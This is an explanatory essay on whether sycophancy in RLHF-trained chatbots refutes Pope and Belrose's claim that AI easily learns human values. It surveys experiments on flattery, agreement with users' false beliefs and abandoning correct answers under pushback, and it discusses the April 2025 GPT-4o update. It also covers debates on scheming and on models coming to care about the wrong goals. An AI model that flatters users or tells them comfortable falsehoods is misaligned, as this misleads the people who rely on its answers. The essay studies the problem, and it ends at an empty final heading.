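# Does sycophancy in RLHF-trained models refute Pope and Belrose's claim that values are easy to learn?

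## What do Pope and Belrose mean by "values are easy to learn"?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act on human values. Many people in the field think it is hard, and some think that failure could end in human extinction. In late 2023, AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued the opposite in an essay called "AI is easy to control", published on their AI Optimists website. They put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering" (quoted in Byrnes 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). One of their reasons for this low estimate was that human values are easy for an AI to learn.

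Many chatbots praise weak poems and abandon correct answers when the user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, above all by agreeing with a false belief or praising weak work. It appears in models whose developers were trying to make them honest and helpful, so it looks like a case of values that training failed to teach. How much it counts against Pope and Belrose's claim depends on what they meant by "easy to learn", and understanding that requires some knowledge of how developers build a chatbot.

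### From text predictor to assistant

Developers begin with a base model, a neural network trained only to predict text. The training algorithm, gradient descent, compares the network's guess about the next word with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have improved the guess. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any document, from a physics lecture to a con man's letter. It is not yet an assistant, but Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks most of a finished chatbot's inclinations come from this stage.

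Next comes supervised fine-tuning. People write examples of good answers, and the developers train the base model to imitate them.

Imitation only goes as far as the examples do, so developers then collect judgements. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such choices they fit a preference model, which gives any answer a score r. In the usual version, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

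P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict that people will choose A half the time. A one-point lead for A raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The scores represent only these predicted choices, so an answer's score rises whether people pick it because it is true or because it agrees with them.

In the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant drifts far from its fine-tuned starting point, because a model optimized too hard for the score tends to find strange answers that score well but read badly.

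What the developers intend and what they reward can therefore differ. They intend honest help, and the training signal is a prediction of what people will choose. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, makes the point against Pope and Belrose in passing: RLHF shapes a system into one whose outputs make graders click on the thumbs-up, and graders need not prefer the system itself. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, conceded a related limit in 2023. In a passage that appears in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, they wrote that methods such as RLHF "rely on humans' ability to supervise AI". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI.)

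### The argument about values

Most of the essay is about control. Pope and Belrose point out that developers can adjust every weight in a network directly, choose everything it sees, and rerun an experiment as often as they like. Parents and dog trainers mostly succeed without being able to do any of this.

Pope and Belrose's argument about values is a fallback in case future AIs think too fast for people to supervise directly. Even then, they write, it will be easy to "instill our values into an AI". In the wording that Samin quotes, they reason that values are "shared and understood by almost everyone in a society" and so "cannot be very complex". They contrast morality with science, which can grow without limit because specialists divide the labour and nobody has to know all of it. Everybody needs morality, so it has to stay "simple enough to be learned by children within a few years".

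Pope and Belrose argue that because values are simple, a network should learn them early, before it acquires the much harder skills that would make it dangerous. As evidence, they cite the language models of 2023, which they call "already very capable of morally evaluating complex actions", including actions only a superintelligence could take. They conclude that if an AI "learns morality first, it will want to help us" keep it moral as its power grows. Elsewhere in the essay, they make a parallel claim about control, that each generation of controllable AIs can help people control the next.

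Pope and Belrose come closest to defining "values" when they remark that nearly everyone shares and understands them. That describes common morality, such as not hurting people, keeping promises and not lying, which a seven-year-old has mostly absorbed. It excludes individual tastes and the questions that divide a society. Some critics set a higher bar. Samin asks whether a superintelligence would aim at "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

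The lower bar is the relevant one for sycophancy, because a model doesn't need a deep moral theory to tell a user that his sums are wrong. But common morality doesn't require complete candour. A child who learns not to lie also learns to thank her grandmother for a sweater she dislikes. A chatbot that goes easy on a beginner's poem may be following ordinary manners. It fails more clearly when it endorses a falsehood that the user will rely on.

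The comparison with children is the weakest part of the argument. Samin objects that children are born wanting much of what their parents want. An alien child with a passion for sorting pebbles could learn our language from our rewards and still care about pebbles. Byrnes similarly thinks that inborn drives explain most of why people turn out decent, and that parents' rewards and punishments explain much less. If so, the speed at which children learn morality shows that it is simple for a creature with human drives, which a neural network doesn't start with.

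Pope and Belrose write that "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system". Belrose explained in a comment on Byrnes's essay that people update the AI's circuitry directly, with optimisers that have access to all of it. Byrnes doubts that this replaces what evolution supplied. On his account, the reward in RLHF approximates the preferences of human adults rather than the drives that produce those preferences. This distinction matters for flattery because adults' preferences include being told that they are right.

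### Knowing, caring and learning in time

"Values are easy to learn" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides have slid between them.

- Knowledge: a model readily comes to know what people value, so that it can predict or explain their moral judgements.
- Internalisation: a model readily comes to base its decisions on those values.
- Order: a model comes to base its decisions on those values before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

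Hardly anyone disputes the claim about knowledge. Samin expects a smart AI to find human values easy to understand. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who criticised the essay on other grounds, agreed in a comment under Byrnes's essay that AI systems should have little difficulty imitating human value judgements. Models have improved since then, and the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes current systems as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human".

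Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, took the knowledge claim to be the whole argument and dismissed it on that basis. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), he accused Pope and Belrose of conflating two predictions: that an AI will be able to work out what humans want, which he called obvious, and that it will care, which he called "the hard bit". He expects an AI to care about things that match human wishes in the narrow conditions of training but stop matching them once conditions change and the AI grows more capable. He compares this to evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, but once humans were clever enough, they invented birth control. They understood reproduction but had come to care about other things that used to go along with it.

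Soares also used a thought experiment to argue that copying a person's pattern of thought does not copy their motives. Suppose an AI were trained on a huge record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it reasoned just as he did. That same reasoning might lead the AI to conclude that it isn't human, that strange beings are trying to use it, and that it should find out what it really wants before helping them.

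Replying under Soares's post, Pope, speaking for himself and not for Belrose, said that Soares had misread the essay, which Soares said he had only skimmed. Pope said the section on values was about the order in which a network learns concepts, and how easily it internalises human values compared with other features it could base decisions on, not about whether an AI would know human values. In his view, a network can easily learn human values and "hook up" its decisions to them, which means that as learning capacity rises, an aligned AI should arrive before one that could destroy civilisation by itself. He also rejected the analogy with evolution, arguing that the causes of evolution's results have no counterpart in machine learning.

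Pope's reply makes clear that he was claiming models internalise values, and in the right order. It does less to show that the essay supports this claim. One commenter in the same thread said that the essay's examples were of models evaluating actions and grasping a simple moral rule, "not of caring". That seems right. A model's skill at judging moral cases is good evidence of moral knowledge, but showing that this knowledge guides its decisions takes a further argument.

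Other people in the thread tried to supply one. One cited research suggesting that fine-tuning favours concepts a model can already extract easily. If a base model represents human values well, a little training should then be enough to connect them to its behaviour. Another pointed out that GPT-4 does the tasks it is asked to do, rather than only showing that it understands them. This commenter argued that when a stranger helps you, you take it as some evidence that the stranger cares, even though other explanations are possible, and that the same modest inference should hold for an AI.

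Samin's essay separately challenges the claim about order. Even if a weak model acts on something like human values, further training may find a more general and capable way of pursuing goals, and gradient descent doesn't guarantee that the model's original goals will carry over. A capable system can score well with almost any goal if it understands that it needs to score well, so learning morality first would offer no protection. Pope and Belrose answer that a moral AI would want to stay moral. Samin accepts this for an AI that is smart and coherent enough to protect its own values, which leaves open whether an early model would be smart and coherent enough to do so.

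### The objection from sycophancy

Pope's reply moves the dispute to what models do, and there sycophancy becomes relevant. The objection runs as follows:

1. If human values were easy for a model to internalise, then training meant to produce honest help would produce honest help.
2. Models that have gone through such training flatter and agree instead.
3. So human values are not easy for a model to internalise.

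The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Experiments can test premise 2, but the word "instead" needs some care, since a chatbot that caves in one conversation out of fifty has failed much less badly than one that caves in half of them. The words "meant to" in premise 1 assume that developers rewarded the honesty they intended to teach. Training can teach honesty only so far as it rewards honesty, and a defender of Pope and Belrose may reply that the developers rewarded something else.

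The objection has force because Pope's claim is comparative. He says values are easy to internalise compared with other features a model could base its decisions on. "What this user would like to hear" is one of those other features, and a sycophantic model seems to rely on it instead of on values. The appeal to behaviour, which came from a commenter under Soares's post and not from Pope or Belrose, can also support the objection. If GPT-4's willingness to finish a task is some evidence that it cares about the user, then a model's willingness to tell the user a comfortable falsehood is some evidence that it doesn't, or that it cares about the wrong thing.

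A defender of the claim also can't dismiss the evidence by saying it comes from the wrong kind of AI. Byrnes complained that the essay would not apply to future AIs built very differently from today's language models, and Belrose "flatly" denied in her comment that the arguments depend on such models at all. But both accept that the essay applies to language models trained with human feedback, which are what the sycophancy experiments use.

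Soares, Samin and Marks do not cite those experiments in their published replies to the essay. Marks, who worries about training AIs to look good to their evaluators, comes closest. In *AI #114: Liars, Sycophants and Cheaters* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, drew a similar lesson from untrustworthy behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, calling it a sign of "much bigger problems down the line". But he was discussing the trend in those products, not Pope and Belrose's argument. Belrose and Pope's own follow-up, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), deals with scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals while it plans to gain power, whereas flattery needs no such plan. So a critic can build the numbered argument from the sycophancy papers, but nobody named here has put it to Pope and Belrose in that form.

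Sycophancy directly challenges the claim about internalisation but barely affects the claim about knowledge. A model that gives the right answer when asked neutrally, then abandons it when the user disapproves, evidently knew the right answer. Flattery even requires a fair grasp of what people want.

The claim about order is harder to refute. Pope said only that models would become aligned before they became able to destroy civilisation, which allows for some weak models to be misaligned, and a sycophantic chatbot is far from having that power. To use sycophancy against this claim, a critic must also argue that it persists or gets worse as models become more capable.

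## Does RLHF make models sycophantic?

Chatbots trained with RLHF flatter people, but that doesn't show that RLHF taught them to. A model could also learn to flatter from the text it first learns to predict, or from the example answers it later learns to imitate.

### How the assistants of 2023 behaved

The best-known tests come from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2) to comment on poems, arguments and maths solutions. The assistants usually commented more warmly if the user claimed to have written the piece or to like it, and more coldly if the user said they disliked it, than they did on the same piece without such a remark.

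The researchers also asked factual questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. That figure counts apologies, which an assistant can make without changing its answer, but the assistants often did replace a right answer with a wrong one, even after stating high confidence in the right one. When a user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were "really not sure", LLaMA 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. GPT-4 was the least affected. In the remaining test, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants could name the right poet if asked, but they often repeated the user's error, for example by discussing John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath.

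These results show that the five assistants were sycophantic, but not which stage of training caused it, since all five had gone through other training before they were trained on human feedback. To find the cause, researchers have to compare a model with earlier versions of itself.

### Agreement before any RLHF

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had made such a comparison a year earlier, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They showed models a short self-introduction from a user with some view on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asked the models whether they agreed with a statement on that subject. The questions had no correct answers, so the researchers counted how often the models sided with the user.

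Perez and colleagues found that models' agreement with users rose steeply with model size but barely changed with the number of RLHF steps, including zero. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, take this to mean that large pretrained models already agreed with users and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced the tendency. Perez and colleagues suspected that the models had learned it from web forums, where people often talk to others who share their views, but they did fault RLHF for failing to train it away. People often cite their paper as evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, describe it that way in one passage and more cautiously in another.

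The blogger nostalgebraist found this strange, because a base model has little reason to predict that a character labelled "Assistant" will share the user's opinions. In 2023, nostalgebraist reran the questions about AI research on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci agreed with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no leaning, and larger base models did so no more often than small ones. In an earlier run of the same questions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, agreed with the user more than 90% of the time. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning only on text-davinci-003. It had made text-davinci-002 with a kind of supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-001, an older model made the same way, agreed with the user only about 60% of the time. From this, nostalgebraist concluded that changes in the fine-tuning data mattered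 more than the choice of training algorithm.

It is still unclear why Anthropic's base models agreed with users when OpenAI's did not. One reader suggested that the "zero steps" models were not true base models, since Anthropic sometimes began by training a model to imitate a polite and helpful assistant, but Perez answered that the models in the paper had no such training. Perez wondered whether the two tests had scored the answers differently, but nostalgebraist tried both methods and got similar results. Another reader thought that a base model copies whatever kind of website the prompt resembles, so small differences in wording or training data could determine whether it agrees with the user. That is plausible, because a base model has no settled character.

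Wei and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the same kinds of opinion question on the base model PaLM and on Flan-PaLM, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on instructions. The smallest version repeated the user's opinion 26% more often after this fine-tuning, which involved no RLHF. Agreement also rose by about 20% when the model grew from 8 billion to 62 billion weights, and by another 10% when it grew to 540 billion. The fine-tuned models even endorsed claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user did, although all but the smallest rejected them nearly every time when asked neutrally.

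More fine-tuning could also reduce sycophancy. Wei and colleagues trained Flan-PaLM on simple claims paired with imaginary users' opinions, which were unrelated to whether the claims were true. Afterwards the larger models rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user thought, even though the new data contained no sums. The method worked only when the researchers left out claims whose truth the model did not already know, and the smallest model agreed with every false sum after the training. On opinion questions the improvement was at most 10%. These results mildly support Pope and Belrose's claim, since the larger models generalised from a short period of training, but researchers first had to notice the problem and design training to fix it.

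### Reinforcement learning on Claude 2

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tracked sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning and found that two kinds increased, slanting feedback towards the user's tastes and repeating the user's mistakes. But the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, which they took as a sign that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had contributed too. They added that training should have removed the sycophancy if the preference model had strongly discouraged it, but the sycophancy remained.

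They also tried best-of-N sampling, drawing N answers from a model and keeping the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. Raising N from 1 to 32 made slanted feedback more common, but the chosen answers followed users' wrong suggestions less often and repeated fewer of users' mistakes. If the preference model simply favoured sycophancy, every kind should have become more common.

The same preference model was therefore associated with more repeated mistakes in one experiment and fewer in the other. The different starting models may explain part of this, because the best-of-N answers came from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, not from Claude 2. Reinforcement learning can also push a model towards answers it would almost never have produced in 32 tries. A preference model also rewards several qualities at once, including truth. When the researchers added a request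 for truthfulness to the start of each conversation, the same preference model selected less sycophantic answers, so without that request it had ranked some honest answers too low.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call the evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy "mostly observational". They note that this evidence often does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the algorithm that optimises for it.

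### The problem of chatbot transcripts

These results came up again in the comments on *the void* (2025), an essay in which nostalgebraist worried that writing about misbehaving AIs could teach models to misbehave. One commenter objected that sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning, and suggested testing whether a base model made to play a chatbot would also flatter people. nostalgebraist replied that researchers had already run such tests and found that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, which increased it little if at all. But nostalgebraist granted that preference data sometimes favour sycophantic answers, so training hard enough on them would presumably have a strong effect. The commenter gave up the claim that reinforcement learning was the main cause, but pointed out that Claude 2's feedback score had risen from about 20% to 30%, a relative increase of half.

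Another commenter accepted nostalgebraist's account of the published studies but doubted that it applied to newer products. The commenter argued that developers had begun to train much harder on user approval in 2024, and that the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 resulted from reinforcement learning.

The same commenter raised a problem with testing any recent base model. Web text collected after about late 2023 contains huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations. If RLHF originally made ChatGPT sycophantic, a newer base model can learn from those conversations that chatbots agree with people, and will do the same when a prompt casts it as a chatbot. Its own RLHF might then add no sycophancy, because the model is already about as sycophantic as the reward would make it. Comparing the model before and after RLHF would suggest that RLHF doesn't cause sycophancy, even though RLHF on an older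 model had caused it originally.

Learning from ChatGPT can't fully explain sycophancy in base models, because PaLM and the base models that Perez and colleagues tested in 2022 were too old to have learned from it.

### Following models through each stage

More recent studies use open models. Some developers of these models publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage of training. Many open models are trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of classic RLHF. DPO trains the assistant on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate preference model.

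Studies that compare only the base model with the finished assistant tend to attribute sycophancy to assistant training. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, had models argue for a position and then had a user disagree without giving a reason. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B kept to its position 94% of the time, and the finished assistant did so 45% of the time. The gap nearly disappeared in larger models, and it reversed in Qwen 2.5 72B, where the base model scored 89% and the assistant 100%.

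In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues added misleading cues, such as a user's wrong guess, to multiple-choice questions. The base Llama 3.1 8B model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one in 11 cases, while the assistant version did so in about 5,950. Three other model families showed a similar pattern, but in the fifth, Qwen 2.5, the base model switched more often than the assistant. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter and write some of its pretraining text, which fits the worry about transcripts, though Gupta and colleagues could not test that explanation.

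Yao and colleagues separated the stages in 13 checkpoints from five families. They started from the observation that a model may change its answer because the user's claim moved it a long way, or because it hardly favoured its own answer to begin with. They measured the lead of the model's answer A over the suggested answer X:

lead = log P(A) − log P(X)

The "push" is how much the user's claim reduces this lead. The model can switch to X only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the wrong one 5%. Its lead is 2.9, so a push of 2 isn't enough to change its answer. If the probabilities are 50% and 25%, the lead is only 0.7 and the same push changes the answer.

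When a prompt included a claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B", every base model already shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Assistant training did not reduce this shift, but it made the preferred answer's lead over the alternatives two to twenty times larger. The finished models therefore often changed their answers less than their base models did. Gupta and colleagues found the reverse with different prompts.

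Caving in conversation developed differently. When a user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every checkpoint with assistant training changed correct answers more often than its base model, including the answers it had favored most strongly. In the Tülu 3 family, the rate of caving peaked after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage.

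This accounts for much of the earlier disagreement, since Perez and Wei tested opinions stated in the prompt while Hong and colleagues tested pushback. It also strengthens the objection to Pope and Belrose. A model that gives some weight to a professor's word may be treating it as evidence, which is reasonable. Dropping a correct answer because someone expressed doubt is much closer to flattery, and in these models it came from the training meant to make them good assistants.

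In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models for sycophancy in three ways. They disputed the models' correct answers, stated the user's opinion before asking for the model's, and asked for advice on personal problems to see whether the models flattered the user. Each cell gives the sycophancy score in percent for the base model, then after supervised fine-tuning, then after preference training.

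| Model | Rebuttals | Opinions | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66 → 53 → 48 | 71 → 92 → 92 | 41 → 77 → 74 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78 → 61 → 64 | 72 → 80 → 82 | 53 → 84 → 88 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59 → 51 → 45 | 72 → 85 → 92 | 48 → 75 → 74 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's largest rise on opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check and involves no human approval. But these results have a version of the transcript problem, because frontier chatbots that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data for these models.

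Preference training can still make a model much more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also tested OLMo 3 7B. It abandoned correct answers under pushback 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues saw a much smaller rise in the same model, perhaps because their rebuttals went as far as offering justifications and citations, which already changed most of its answers before DPO.

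Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the way OLMo's developers built its preference data. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model caves 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training on these pairs alone gave a caving rate of 35%, and swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, reduced it to 0.6%. The researchers found no explicit examples of caving in the data. The official Tülu 3, whose preference data was built differently, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, but the caving rate more than doubled when the researchers substituted pairs like OLMo's.

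Huang and Cai (2026) conducted the widest survey, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, which covers 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then compared the effects of a user's disagreement and a neutral remark. In most lineages, models yielded to users before assistant training began, and that training then raised or lowered how often they yielded, typically by about 11 percentage points. This seems to conflict with Yao's tests, where base models were steadier, but a model may defend an answer less firmly if it did not produce it.

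Huang and Cai also found mixed support for the idea that base models learn sycophancy from assistant-style text. The amount by which disagreement raised OLMo 3 7B's chance of dropping a verdict grew from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after developers added instruction data late in pretraining. But Apertus 8B also saw instruction-style text in pretraining, and it showed little of this effect until supervised fine-tuning. Part of what produces sycophancy may form much earlier. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii and colleagues found internal patterns for traits including sycophancy within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, and boosting those early patterns still changed the finished assistant's behaviour.

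The objection to Pope and Belrose can hold even if RLHF didn't originally cause sycophancy, because the objection's premise concerns everything developers do to turn a base model into an honest assistant. A defender of Pope and Belrose who blames the training signal has more to explain, since a badly chosen reward cannot account for sycophancy that a model learned by imitation before it received any reward.

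## Is sycophancy a flawed training signal or a failure to learn values?

A defender of Pope and Belrose can argue that assistants flatter people because training rewarded it. People who compared answers tended to prefer agreement, the preference model learned that tendency, and the assistant learned it from the preference model. Sycophancy would then show only that developers rewarded the wrong behavior, not that values are hard to learn. Since the model learned what was rewarded so well, it might have learned good values just as easily if training had rewarded them.

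Neither Pope nor Belrose seems to have made this reply in print, but their defenders could. A 2023 comment by Belrose under her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* partly supports it. She proposed that to "internalize" a goal is to "keep pursuing the goal in new situations". By that definition, a model that was rewarded for agreeing and still agrees with new users about new subjects has internalised a goal very well, although the wrong one.

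Some of her other remarks fit the reply less well. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) credits RLHF with producing "helpful and harmless assistants" and calls the distinction between "inner" and "outer" alignment false. Outer alignment means rewarding the right behaviour, and inner alignment means getting the model to adopt the goal behind the reward. The reply blames sycophancy on a failure of outer alignment, so it needs something like the distinction Belrose rejected.

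The rival diagnosis is that training gave models a fair chance to learn honesty and they learned to please people instead. It resembles the gap that Soares described in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* between working out what humans want and caring about it. Three questions help to separate the diagnoses:

- Does the model know the truth? If it repeats a user's error out of ignorance, neither diagnosis applies.
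- Does the training signal favour agreement when the user is wrong? The reply requires that it does.
- Does the model drift towards agreement even when the signal favours truth? If so, the signal can't be to blame.

Models often do know the truth, since they give the right answer when asked neutrally. The other two questions are harder.

### What human raters rewarded

Sharma and colleagues looked for a bias towards agreement in the human choices that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a model that predicts which answer people chose:

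P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₂₃f₂₃))

Each f is +1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if both show it equally. Each a measures how much that feature influenced the raters. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it. A preference model with 52 billion weights, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features seem to account for much of what can be predicted about the raters' choices.

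Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

So raters did reward agreement, but this result doesn't show what they rewarded when agreement and truth conflicted. An answer can be true and agree with the user only if the user is right. When the user is wrong, which of two answers raters prefer depends on whether they give more weight to agreement or truth, and on everything else in the answers.

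### When the user is wrong

To test such conflicts, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each, they wrote a prompt in which a user states the misconception and asks for a comment, and prepared three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agrees with the user. They then scored the replies with Claude 2's preference model.

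The agreeing answer outscored the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the explained correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for flattery than it sounds. The researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare correction only told the user that they were wrong. A reader could prefer the fuller answer without caring for flattery. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but the "hardest" misconceptions were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. If the preference model had similar gaps in its knowledge, some of its errors came from ignorance.

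Human raters had similar trouble. Sharma and colleagues showed five crowd-workers each pair of answers, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation, and didn't let them look anything up. The workers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's conversation with a chatbot, so they had no error of their own to defend unless they shared the misconception. Their mistakes probably had more to do with persuasive writing and missing knowledge than with vanity. Either way, when raters make this mistake, a model in training gets a higher score for endorsing a falsehood.

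Better evidence for the reply is that Claude 2's preference model selected less sycophantic answers when a request for truthfulness preceded each conversation. The model needed no retraining, so it could evidently detect more about truth than its ordinary scores reflected, and developers had trained the assistant on those ordinary scores. A critic can point out, though, that the preference model is itself a neural network trained on human judgements, and that it too did not fully use what it had learned about truth until prompted to.

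The researchers also estimated how much a perfect scorer would reduce sycophancy. They told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers from it for each misconception, and kept the answer each scorer ranked highest. On the hardest misconceptions, that answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the Claude 2 preference model and about 25% of the time with a perfect scorer, which always ranks truthful answers first. Both scorers ranked answers produced in the same way, so the 50-point difference is due to the scoring. In the remaining 25% of cases, the model presumably never wrote a truthful answer.

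### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Shapira and colleagues worked out how training can magnify a modest preference for agreement among raters into conspicuous flattery. They start from the usual form of RLHF, which penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. For a given prompt, ideal training would multiply the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. β measures optimisation pressure and is larger when the penalty is weaker.

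Now divide the possible answers into those that endorse the user's false belief and those that correct it. In the simplest case, every endorsing answer earns one reward and every correction earns another. If Δ is the endorsing answers' advantage, the theorem reduces to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βΔ)

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time (odds of 0.43). If agreeing has a reward advantage of Δ = 0.5, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds by 1.65, so the model agrees 41% of the time. With β = 4, training multiplies them by 7.39, and the model agrees 76% of the time. Under the standard formula for preference models, a reward advantage of 0.5 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. A fairly mild preference among raters can therefore produce a model that usually agrees with false beliefs.

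If the reward favours correction by the same amount, so that Δ = −0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 21% at β = 1 and to about 5% at β = 4. The formula therefore predicts that some sycophancy will survive RLHF even with a correct signal if the pressure is weak. Its survival does not prove the second diagnosis, that honesty is hard for a model to learn.

Real rewards vary within each group, which complicates the rule. Under weak pressure, the direction of change depends on which group has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can reverse that direction. Knowing which kind of answer raters usually choose is not enough to predict the direction either. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing answers win nearly every comparison but still have the lower average reward, because a few of them lose very badly.

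They then tested three public reward models on several thousand prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the language model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. On 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses received a higher average reward.

This tilt in the reward predicted how sycophancy changed when the researchers applied best-of-N sampling to another model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is the most direct evidence here for the flawed-signal reply, because behaviour followed the signal in both directions.

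The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, so the reward models may have been rewarding an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself. The largest of the three models had about 7 billion weights, and the results may not apply to the much bigger ones that AI companies often use. The models also scored correction higher on most prompts, so a defender can't describe the signal as simply a reward for flattery.

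A deeper limitation is that the theorem leaves out the subject of Pope's claim, which is what a network learns and generalises most readily. The theorem treats each prompt separately and assumes that training finds the ideal answer probabilities for it. Actual training adjusts one set of weights, so what a model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others. Best-of-N sampling can't test Pope's claim either, because choosing among a model's answers doesn't change its weights.

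### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the reward signal used to train GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. It finished releasing the updated model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

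OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

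OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it went with the users' verdict and released the update. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy, so the training had plainly rewarded behaviour that OpenAI did not intend, as the reply requires.

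The incident also fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since someone with a mistaken belief is likely to reward an answer that shares it. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own messages, whereas Sharma's crowd-workers rated answers to other people's.

But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, so this was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI also presented its explanation as an early assessment. The explanation is also compatible with a failure to learn values. If the main reward signal was limiting sycophancy, something else was already encouraging it before OpenAI added the thumbs-up data. That could have been another reward signal or an inclination the model had acquired earlier in training.

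### Sycophancy that no rater rewarded

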